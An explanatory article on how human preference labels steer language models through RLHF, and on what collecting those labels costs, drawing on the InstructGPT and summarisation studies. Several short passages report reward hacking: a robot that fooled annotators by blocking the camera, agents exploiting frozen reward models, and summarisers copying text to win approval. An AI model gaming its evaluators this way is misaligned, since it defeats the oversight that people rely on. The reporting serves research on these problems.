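# Human preference labels as a bottleneck in steering generative models, and crowdsourced feedback datasets as a remedy

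## How human judgements steer a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other content on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are generative models that produce text. Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text. They then steer it by showing people two or more of its outputs for the same request, asking which is better, and adjusting the model towards the outputs that people chose. Each judgement is called a preference label, and the people who give the labels are called annotators. The best-known way of using the labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gained wide attention with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

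Each preference label takes a person's time and carries little information, and developers cannot collect more labels from the web as they do with ordinary text. This shortage has led several groups to gather labels from volunteers or the public and publish them as crowdsourced feedback datasets.

### Why a text model needs steering

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly practices predicting the next token in a stretch of text. Developers often use 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *Lecture 1* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert. Lambert calls the result "a glorified autocomplete model".

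The introduction to the RLHF Book compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gives the name George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, the rights of plant breeders and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a steered model, answers in two sentences that name Bush and give the dates of both his terms, then stops.

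Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave another example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If someone asks GPT-3, a pretrained OpenAI model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce explanations of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were text from a web page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

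Training a model directly to give helpful answers would need a loss, a number that a formula can compute and that falls as the model improves. This is easy for next-token prediction, where each prediction can be checked against the real next token, but nobody has such a formula for helpfulness. Researchers have tried substitutes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes BLEU, a standard automatic score for translations, as a poor proxy that gives degenerate results when a model trains against it directly. Reliable automatic checks do exist in some fields, such as testing whether a sum is right, and since late 2024 developers have relied on them increasingly for mathematics and code. Tone, clarity and tact have no such check, so developers still use people's preferences for these.

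People also write good answers for the model to copy, but judging is usually less work than writing. Most readers can pick the better of two limericks without being able to write either. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They give yes-or-no questions as an exception, because anyone able to judge the answer could have supplied it. If the user also wants an explanation, judging is again easier, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to write. The assumption is weakest for work too complex for the judge to follow, and Leike and colleagues expected that developers would eventually reach such tasks.

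### The three stages

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang and colleagues described, established what became the usual procedure.

In the first stage, annotators write good replies to a set of prompts (the text that users type in). Developers then continue training the model to predict the next token, using only these examples. Through this training, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the basic form of an exchange, in which a question gets an answer.

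The second stage uses preference labels. The fine-tuned model produces several replies to each new prompt, annotators choose between them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned one. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single score for a prompt and reply.

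The third stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Lambert's *Training Overview* explains it with a thermostat that first switches the heater on and off at random, receives reward when the room is near its target temperature, and over many trials learns to heat the room only when it is cold. In each RLHF trial, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for changing too much from the starting model.

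In the third stage, the reward model judges outputs so that annotators don't have to. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) noted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of trials, far more than anyone could afford to have a person judge. Developers can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the improved model and training a new reward model on them, though Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had been through only the first stage.

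OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that steering a model with human judgements took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining. Even so, annotators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

### From a choice to a score

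Annotators give choices, and the reward model has to give scores. The link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a wider gap gives a more lopsided prediction. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate who will win. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the annotators' example replies averaged 0.

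The loss for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives output A a score of 1.2 and output B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will prefer A. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training then moves the two scores apart in the first case and together in the second. The push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the output the annotator rejected, so it is 2.7 times as strong in the second case. A reward model that had learned nothing and gave every output the same score would have a loss of 0.69 on every comparison.

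Annotators make mistakes, and the plain formula heavily penalizes a confident prediction when a single mistaken label contradicts it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every prediction below 95%.

### How little one label carries

The information in a human judgement can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A comparison has two possible results, so it carries at most 1 bit. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses this limit to prove how many comparisons any method needs to recover a ranking.

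A ranking of several outputs carries fewer bits than the number of pairwise comparisons it settles, because those comparisons overlap. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. An annotator who ranks four outputs settles six pairs, but there are only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. By the reasoning in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014), an order carries the logarithm of that number, here log2(24) or about 4.6 bits. Ranking nine outputs settles 36 pairs but gives at most 18.5 bits.

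Ouyang and colleagues ran into this overlap when their annotators ranked four to nine outputs at a time. When the researchers shuffled all the resulting pairs together and treated them as independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, fitting the training examples but getting worse at predicting new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses.

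These figures are all upper limits, and real labels carry much less information because people disagree. The annotators for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If a label picks the output that people in general prefer 73% of the time, and nothing was known beforehand about which output that was, it provides about 0.16 bits.

The weakness of single labels is clearest when comparing two similar models. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) estimates that a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of catching a real difference needs roughly 2.63/δ² judgements, where δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. If people prefer the new model's output 60% of the time, the test needs about 263 judgements, and at 56% it needs about 731. Halving δ quadruples the number needed. Lee also found that when the difference is spread evenly across all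 sorts of prompts, as it is in most open-ended comparisons, choosing which prompts to judge does not reduce this number.

Lee's calculations are about measuring models, but labels are somewhat more useful in training than the count of bits suggests. A reward model learns from all its labels together, so a judgement on one apology letter helps it score others. It also starts from a pretrained language model, so it needs no labels to learn English. Experiments are needed to find out how much more useful the labels are in training.

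### Forms of label

Comparing pairs is standard, but annotators can also give their opinion in other ways. The last column below is again an upper limit, calculated from the number of possible answers.

| Form | What the annotator does | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Gives one output a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 1 bit |
| Pair | Picks the better of two outputs | 1 bit |
| Ranking of four | Puts four outputs in order | 4.6 bits |
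| Rating, 1 to 7 | Grades one output | 2.8 bits |
| Graded comparison, 8 steps | Says which of two is better, and by how much | 3 bits |

A thumbs-up is the easiest label to collect, because the user rates a single output they were already reading. It doesn't show what the output was better than, so the pairwise loss cannot use it directly. Lambert's *Preference Data* mentions a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization that trains on such one-sided signals.

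Ratings appear to carry more information than pairwise comparisons, but one person's 5 may be another's 6. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found them easier to give in some tasks, and the comparisons proved as useful for learning what people preferred. Ouyang and colleagues collected grades from 1 to 7, along with yes/no answers to questions such as whether an output gave harmful advice, but they trained the reward model on rankings. Lambert reports that developers also tend to reduce graded comparisons, which record how strongly someone prefers one output, to a plain choice before training. Meta's team included the strength of preference in the loss for its Llama 2 model but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

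Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank outputs to speed up data collection. Ranking four outputs gives the same six comparisons as judging six separate pairs, but the annotator reads four outputs instead of twelve.

Ties can help train a reward model because they are evidence that two scores should be close. Christiano and colleagues kept them, counting each as half a vote for each side, and found them informative as long as there were not too many. Lee discards them because a tie does not show which of two models is better.

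### Training without a separate reward model

Reinforcement learning is difficult to run, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to avoid it. The method starts from a known formula that gives, for any reward, the model that best balances high reward against drift from the starting model. Rearranged, the formula expresses an output's reward in terms of how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the starting model was. When this expression replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula, the one term that is hard to compute cancels out. The result is a loss that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each preferred output relative to the rejected one while limiting drift from the starting model.

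In tests by its inventors on models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation did as well as or better than reinforcement learning at summarising and single-turn dialogue. Lambert's view in 2026 is that reinforcement learning still gives better results in the end, for developers who can afford to run it. Direct preference optimisation needs no separate reward model and much less computing, but it doesn't reduce the need for labels, since every term in its loss is computed from a pair of outputs that someone has already compared.

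Developers cannot always reuse preference labels collected for another model. Labels work best when annotators have judged outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own tendencies. Companies can spend hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars collecting these labels, and as of 2026 Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with their collection methods. Anyone else who wants to steer a model has to decide where to get labels and how many are enough.

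## The 2017 experiment that taught robots and game players from a few hours of judgements

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind studied how many labels are enough. They worked with agents, which are programs that choose actions, instead of text. Their agents moved simple robots in a physics simulator or played Atari video games. The team estimated that the amount of human feedback had to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands before people could teach such agents affordably.

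Each Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. A person watching all of it for 40 hours a week would need 23 weeks to train one agent at one game.

Other ways of setting a goal don't suit every task. There is no known formula for scoring how well a robot scrambles an egg or how helpful a chatbot is. A person can demonstrate a task for the agent to copy, but not when the agent has many joints and a body very unlike a human's. Earlier researchers had trained agents from comparisons, but their annotators compared whole attempts at much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of one to two seconds instead. They estimate that they gathered about 100 times as many comparisons for less than 10 times the human time.

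### From clips to rewards

The method runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that the reward model, which the paper calls a reward predictor, scores highly. In the second, the software sends pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour to a person to compare. In the third, the reward model trains on the person's judgements, and its updated scores go back to the agent.

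The annotators were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They saw two clips and had to pick the one "in which better things happen". They could answer left, right, tie or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. For Atari, the annotators first had to play the game for five minutes.

The reward model scores single steps, although people judge whole clips. An Atari clip lasts 25 steps, so the software adds up 25 scores for each clip and puts the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. Over many labels, the model learns which moments tend to appear in the preferred clips, and it can then score the millions of steps that nobody watched. With 5,500 labels, annotators saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or about 0.5%.

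To allow for 10% random answers, the method replaces the predicted probability P with 0.9 × P + 0.05. Suppose the model gives one clip a 99.9% chance of being preferred and the annotator picks the other. The loss is 6.9 without the adjustment and 3.0 with it, so a single mistaken answer has less effect on the model.

The 2017 experiment allowed for 10% of answers being random, which amounts to 5% wrong labels because half of random answers are right by chance. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a direct follow-up, found that its contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs.

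### What a few hours of labels achieved

Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons would take about 47 minutes at 4 seconds each. With 700 human labels, agents on eight simulated robot tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, which the researchers hid from the learner and used for checking. Training was less stable, though, and each human result came from a single run. An author did the labelling on two of the tasks.

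The researchers also ran the method with simulated labels, which a program computes from the true reward without error. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the robot task. With a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels were clearly better, because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Agents trained with 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers guess that the reward model assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes just before success, which makes learning easier.

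Results on the seven Atari games were mixed. Ibarz and colleagues later listed approximate scores from the 2017 experiment for six of them, at two quantities of simulated labels:

| Game | Score with 3,300 labels | Score with 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 |

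In four of the games, using two-thirds more labels made no difference. In Beam Rider and Pong, agents trained with the smaller number of labels already played about as well as agents trained on the real score. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent almost never overtook a car by chance, so there was almost no success to reward through simulated labels. Human annotators preferred any clip that showed progress towards passing a car, and their agent beat the one trained on the real score.

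Elsewhere human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often matched about 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest the shortfall came from mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and uneven working hours that bunched the labels together. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

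People can only label behaviour that the agent already produces. Ibarz and colleagues found no progress from labels alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that need long exploration. Adding recordings of an expert player typically halved, across their nine games, the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

The method is most useful when no score exists. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice during training. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about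 1,300. The researchers gave these labels themselves, so the figures may overstate how well the method would work with contractors. An open-source reproduction, *learning from human preferences*, also used human labels to train an Enduro agent to stay alongside other cars.

The agent learns what looks right to the annotator, which can differ from what is right. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but only appeared to, because it placed its hand between the object and the camera. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

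For an Atari game, the team estimated that computing cost about $25 and 5,000 labels cost about $36, assuming five hours of work at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns.

### Choosing the pairs to label

Christiano and colleagues also tried to learn more from each label by choosing which pairs to send to people. They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the labels. For every pair that went to a person, the software drew about ten candidates, computed each model's probability that a person would prefer the first clip, and kept the pair on which the probabilities varied most. If the three probabilities are 90%, 50% and 10%, at least two of the models are badly off, and a label will help correct them. A pair that all three models put at 50% ranks last, even though its outcome is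 uncertain, because the probabilities don't vary.

To test whether choosing pairs by disagreement helped, the researchers ran the same training with random pairs. Choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving interpret the 2017 results as showing an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the method because it did no better than random choice and slowed down the reward model's updates.

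Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer one explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to cross a square to a goal and plotted the stretches of movement that the disagreement rule selected. Most lay outside the area the agent currently visited, so the labels improved the reward model in places that no longer mattered. This explanation fits the later system they tested, which picks clips from a store of past behaviour. It fits the 2017 experiment less well, because Christiano and colleagues drew their candidates from the agent's latest behaviour.

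Another possible cause is that disagreement favours pairs that people can't tell apart. *S-EPOA* (2024), a paper on training robots from preferences, proves that if all the models' errors are equally large, their disagreement grows as the true gap between two clips shrinks. In *DAPPER* (2025), also about robots, human participants called around 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. Christiano and colleagues would have missed this problem because they compared disagreement with random choice using simulated labels, and a program that reads the true reward can tell even close pairs apart.

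The evidence for text has changed over time. Gleave and Irving used an ensemble of reward models to choose 4,096 comparisons of summaries from a pool that people had already labelled, but the ensemble learned no faster than with random choice. They suspect that the models were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained language model. The models' disagreement correlated only weakly with their actual errors, at 0.36 or less.

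Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did much better in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They attached 100 small scoring networks to one shared language model, generated 16 replies to each prompt and asked for a label on the pair the networks disagreed about most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their model matched one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. The saving comes from both choosing pairs and updating the model throughout labelling, and the main comparison doesn't separate the two. The labels came from a simulator, a large reward model trained on human feedback, so it's unclear how much of the saving would hold with human annotators.

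The published pairs suggest that choosing pairs by disagreement need not select near-copies. When the prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment, the networks disagreed most over "positive" against "Neutral" and least over "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." The proof in *S-EPOA* assumes that a model's errors on the two options are independent, but each network probably gives two paraphrases almost the same score, errors included, so the networks disagree little over which is better.

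### Labels go stale

In another test, the researchers gathered all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to endless rallies.

The early labels were accurate, but they described an agent that moved at random. As training changed the agent, it reached situations that no label covered, and the reward model had to extrapolate. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the model can overestimate the reward in such situations, which steers the agent towards the behaviour it misjudges. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to give feedback while the agent learns. They collected labels more slowly as training went on but never stopped. On Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a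 5,500-label run it no longer used the first 2,500.

Ibarz and colleagues showed that a reward model trained on a full set of labels can still fail when reused to train a new agent. They took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents from scratch against them. Although these models had already learned from thousands of labels, none of the new agents did significantly better than agents trained with fresh labels, and in three of the nine games they did much worse. Their predicted reward climbed while their real score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the frozen model. When labelling continues, annotators see such behaviour as soon as it becomes common and can mark it down.

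Hu and colleagues found that recent labels are more useful even when nothing is frozen. When they took 20% or 50% of their pairs from the agent's whole history instead of its recent behaviour, performance on simulated movement tasks fell. An old label is still correct, but it is less useful for training an agent whose behaviour has changed. People therefore have to do some new labelling each time the agent changes.

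### Why long text is different

Much of the saving in human effort in 2017 came from having people compare short video clips instead of single frames. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip, so the team used the shortest clips in that range. On the robot tasks, single frames would have required significantly more comparisons to give the same results.

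Long text can't always be cut up like this, because a paragraph from the middle of an answer can read well while the answer as a whole is wrong. Leike and colleagues gave the example of a novel in their 2018 paper on reward modelling. A reader can comment on spelling and tone from a single paragraph, but not on plot or character development. In such cases, annotators have to read both outputs in full.

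Each agent in 2017 also had a single goal. Teaching a backflip took 900 labels, and teaching an agent to run on one leg took another 800. A chatbot has to handle requests of every kind. However, its reward model starts out already trained on language, while the Atari reward models had to learn to interpret images from scratch.

Gleave and Irving assume that comparing two summaries takes 5 minutes, 75 times as long as the 4 seconds the 2017 contractors took to compare two clips. One person working full time would need over four years to make 100,000 comparisons at 5 minutes each, but less than three weeks at 4 seconds each.

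## What it costs to have people compare texts

In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried the same approach on written text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They steered GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, towards four goals. Two concerned style: continuing a book extract cheerfully, or with vivid physical detail. The other two were summarising Reddit posts and news articles.

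In "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences", annotators picked the best of four texts, so that each reading of the source covered more options. For the style tasks, they read an extract of at most 64 tokens and four continuations of at most 24 tokens each, or up to about 160 tokens in all. For a summary, they read up to 500 tokens of source text and four summaries of up to 75 tokens each, or up to about 800 tokens. Choosing one of four gives at most 2 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit for choosing between two.

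### Short texts and a shortcut

Teaching a model style took relatively few human choices between texts. After training on 5,000 choices, the steered model wrote cheerful continuations that people preferred to the original model's in 88% of cases, and descriptive ones that they preferred in 86%. Training on 20,000 choices instead made no clear difference.

The largest summarisation runs used 60,000 choices, and the results were harder to interpret. People preferred the steered model's summaries to the original model's 96% of the time for Reddit and 91% for news, and to summaries written by people 96% and 84% of the time. The researchers found this worrying, because the model had mostly learned to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Using the first three sentences of the source as the summary narrowly beat the model on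 both.

Copying has the advantage of accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries made only claims that the source supported. For a model trained to imitate human summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. But accuracy doesn't explain why annotators preferred copied sentences to good human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators were mainly checking for copying, which is much faster than judging a summary properly. The annotators were never instructed to penalize copying.

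Ziegler and colleagues bought the labels through Scale AI, a company that organises annotators for AI developers. Scale first taught the task to a few trusted annotators, who answered a set of test questions. It then mixed those questions into the freelancers' work and removed anyone who did badly on them. The published totals exclude the test answers and the discarded work. The team writes that this extra labelling can easily exceed the labelling needed for a short training run.

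Even after this filtering, agreement was low. Two researchers looking at the same four options chose the same one about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. The hired annotators agreed with one another and with the researchers only 38% to 46% of the time.

Part of the trouble was that the system collected labels while the model trained, so Scale had to return them quickly. By the time it identified a careless annotator, some of that person's answers had already gone into the reward model. In one run a programming error reversed the reward, and the model trained towards whatever annotators rated worst. It was soon producing only sexually explicit text while the researchers slept. They later suggested letting every annotator halt a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

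### Summaries under closer supervision

The next OpenAI project put much more effort into the annotators. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, each shorter than 48 tokens. They sent the work to annotators in large batches, which left time to check quality.

The researchers recruited annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New annotators went through paid training, in which they compared summaries the researchers had already judged. For some pairs, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept annotators who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. They paid by the hour rather than per comparison. Annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room,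 at office hours and sometimes in video calls.

Each judgement also had more steps. Before seeing the Reddit post, the annotator wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The annotator then read the post and recorded a preference on a nine-point confidence scale.

The work took "thousands of labeler hours". Every 1,000 hours comes to about 56 seconds per comparison, so even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes each, about 28 times as long as it took to compare two clips in 2017. At the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assume, the total would be 5,400 hours.

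The supervision seems to have worked. On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Agreement fell to about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs and rose to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest. When researchers discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time, so some of the disagreement came from oversight or different readings of the task rather than fixed differences in taste.

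People preferred the summaries of a steered model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from the steered models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about 5 percentage points.

A 6.7-billion-parameter model steered with only the Reddit labels summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

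Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At two minutes per comparison, going from 32,000 to 64,000 would take more than 1,000 hours of labeling. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8 points. Even a better reward model only approximated human preferences, and training too hard against an earlier version made the summaries worse.

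The team wanted to know whether the same labour would have helped more if annotators had written summaries for the model to copy, but it did not find out because collecting that many good examples was "prohibitively expensive".

### Whole answers to any request

InstructGPT had to handle whatever OpenAI's customers typed, which made judging slower and the choice of annotators more important. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. They checked how often candidates agreed with them when flagging sensitive text and ranking outputs, graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts, and asked which groups' sensitivities each person felt able to recognise. The rough cutoff was 75% agreement and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They kept the group small so they could stay in close contact with people who did the work full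 time.

The contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,207 training prompts, so they had between about 133,000 and 299,000 outputs to read. Prompts averaged about 200 tokens, and an output could run to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. At the extreme, an annotator had to read several pages and keep them all in mind to produce one ranking.

The screened contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with 77% for a second group hired from the same suppliers without the test, although the two groups may have judged different outputs. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers then trained reward models on the labels of four-fifths of the contractors. These models predicted the choices of those contractors 72.4% of the time and the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time. The labels therefore captured preferences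 shared by similar annotators, but not necessarily by the wider public.

Annotators preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has the same 175 billion parameters, 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

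Ouyang and colleagues also tested a cheaper method, training separate GPT-3 models on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. A program can grade most tasks in these collections, such as classifying a sentence, whereas about 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

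The table shows the reading load alongside the number of judgements. Agreement in the 2019 study is lower partly because annotators chose among four options.

| Study | Read for one judgement | Judgements | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Two clips of 1 to 2 seconds | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | Not comparable |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | Up to 64 tokens, plus four continuations of up to 24 | 5,000 | 38% (chance: 25%) |
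| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Up to 500 tokens, plus four summaries of up to 75 | 60,000 | 46% (chance: 25%) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | A post of up to about 500 tokens, plus two summaries of up to 48 | 64,832 | 72% (chance: 50%) |
| Ouyang and colleagues | A prompt of about 200 tokens, plus four to nine outputs of up to 1,000 | 33,207 rankings | 73% (chance: 50%) |

### An illustrative budget

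Suppose a developer wants labels on 50,000 pairs of chatbot replies. Three annotators judge each pair, and each judgement takes 3 minutes. These figures are invented but meant to be plausible for replies of a few paragraphs. The job would require 150,000 judgements and 7,500 hours of work. At $20 an hour, wages would come to $150,000, not counting the cost of management or rejected work. Forty people working full time would need nearly five weeks.

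Reading time has the largest effect on cost. Each judgement in this budget costs $1, while comparing two clips in 2017 cost less than 1 cent at the US minimum wage.

Because annotators disagree, a developer may have three of them judge each pair, which triples the bill. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority view of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers' choice counts as correct, a single label carries about 0.14 bits and the majority view about 0.22 bits. One judgement on each of three different pairs gives about 0.43 bits for the same reading time, which helps explain why both later OpenAI teams collected only one label for most comparisons.

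Repeated labels also help identify careless annotators and questions that divide people. As a compromise, Stiennon and colleagues drew 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool. They also found that discarding doubtful labels usually made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better than none, and removing the annotators who agreed least with the others didn't help.

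The hourly rate depends on the expertise required. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors to skip prompts that needed knowledge they lacked, which keeps the labels reliable but leaves the hardest prompts unjudged. If the 50,000 pairs needed specialists at, say, $100 an hour, the same 7,500 hours would cost $750,000.

Management costs include recruitment, training, test questions, answering queries and the researchers' own time, none of which appears in a count of labels. Some of these costs are fixed, and a small project can't spread them over many judgements. The instructions also need continual work. Ouyang and colleagues rewrote theirs throughout the project, and had annotators prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the finished models.

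### How developers buy labels

Most developers buy labels from specialist companies instead of hiring annotators themselves. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the buying process.

Finding a supplier can be hard, because the good ones have more demand than their annotators can handle. They favour large contracts and well-known names, so a new team may have to wait. They often discount the first batches to win a customer. After signing a contract, the buyer and supplier agree on the instructions, which are long documents that set priorities and are meant to cover every awkward case. Buyers have to book work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead, and they can't always postpone it if they decide the labels would be more useful later.

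A small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with a new batch of labels every week. During calibration in the early weeks, the buyer examines the labels, the supplier adjusts the instructions and the annotators, and the buyer discards a larger share of each batch than it will later. If the buyer discards half of the first two batches, for example, it loses one-sixth of all the labels, and each remaining label costs 20% more. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

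The timetable is hard on inexperienced teams. The buyer needs working training software and tests from the first week to be able to tell the supplier what to change. If the model isn't improving, the contract continues anyway, and annotators keep judging outputs from a model the team has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on labels they never use for a finished model. Companies that can afford it repeat the cycle as the model improves, as Meta did in 14 rounds for Llama 2.

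Suppliers' standard terms often forbid buyers to publish the judgements they have bought, so a second developer with the same needs has to pay for them again, and outside researchers can't check their quality. The early summarisation studies were more open. Stiennon and colleagues released all 64,832 of their comparisons, and Ziegler and colleagues released some of theirs.

Lambert also reports cases where suppliers delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Many new teams use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead of human labels. By 2026, developers were also putting much of their human effort into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do.

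### What annotators say about the work

The price a developer pays differs from what the annotator earns. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. It comes from AWU-CWA, a union that represents workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity, a group that campaigns on technology and labour. The sample is small and includes people who rate search results and do other data work, as well as those who give preference labels.

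The workers earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% were paid for waiting. Eight unpaid hours a week would lower the effective pay of someone with the median wage and hours to less than $12 an hour.

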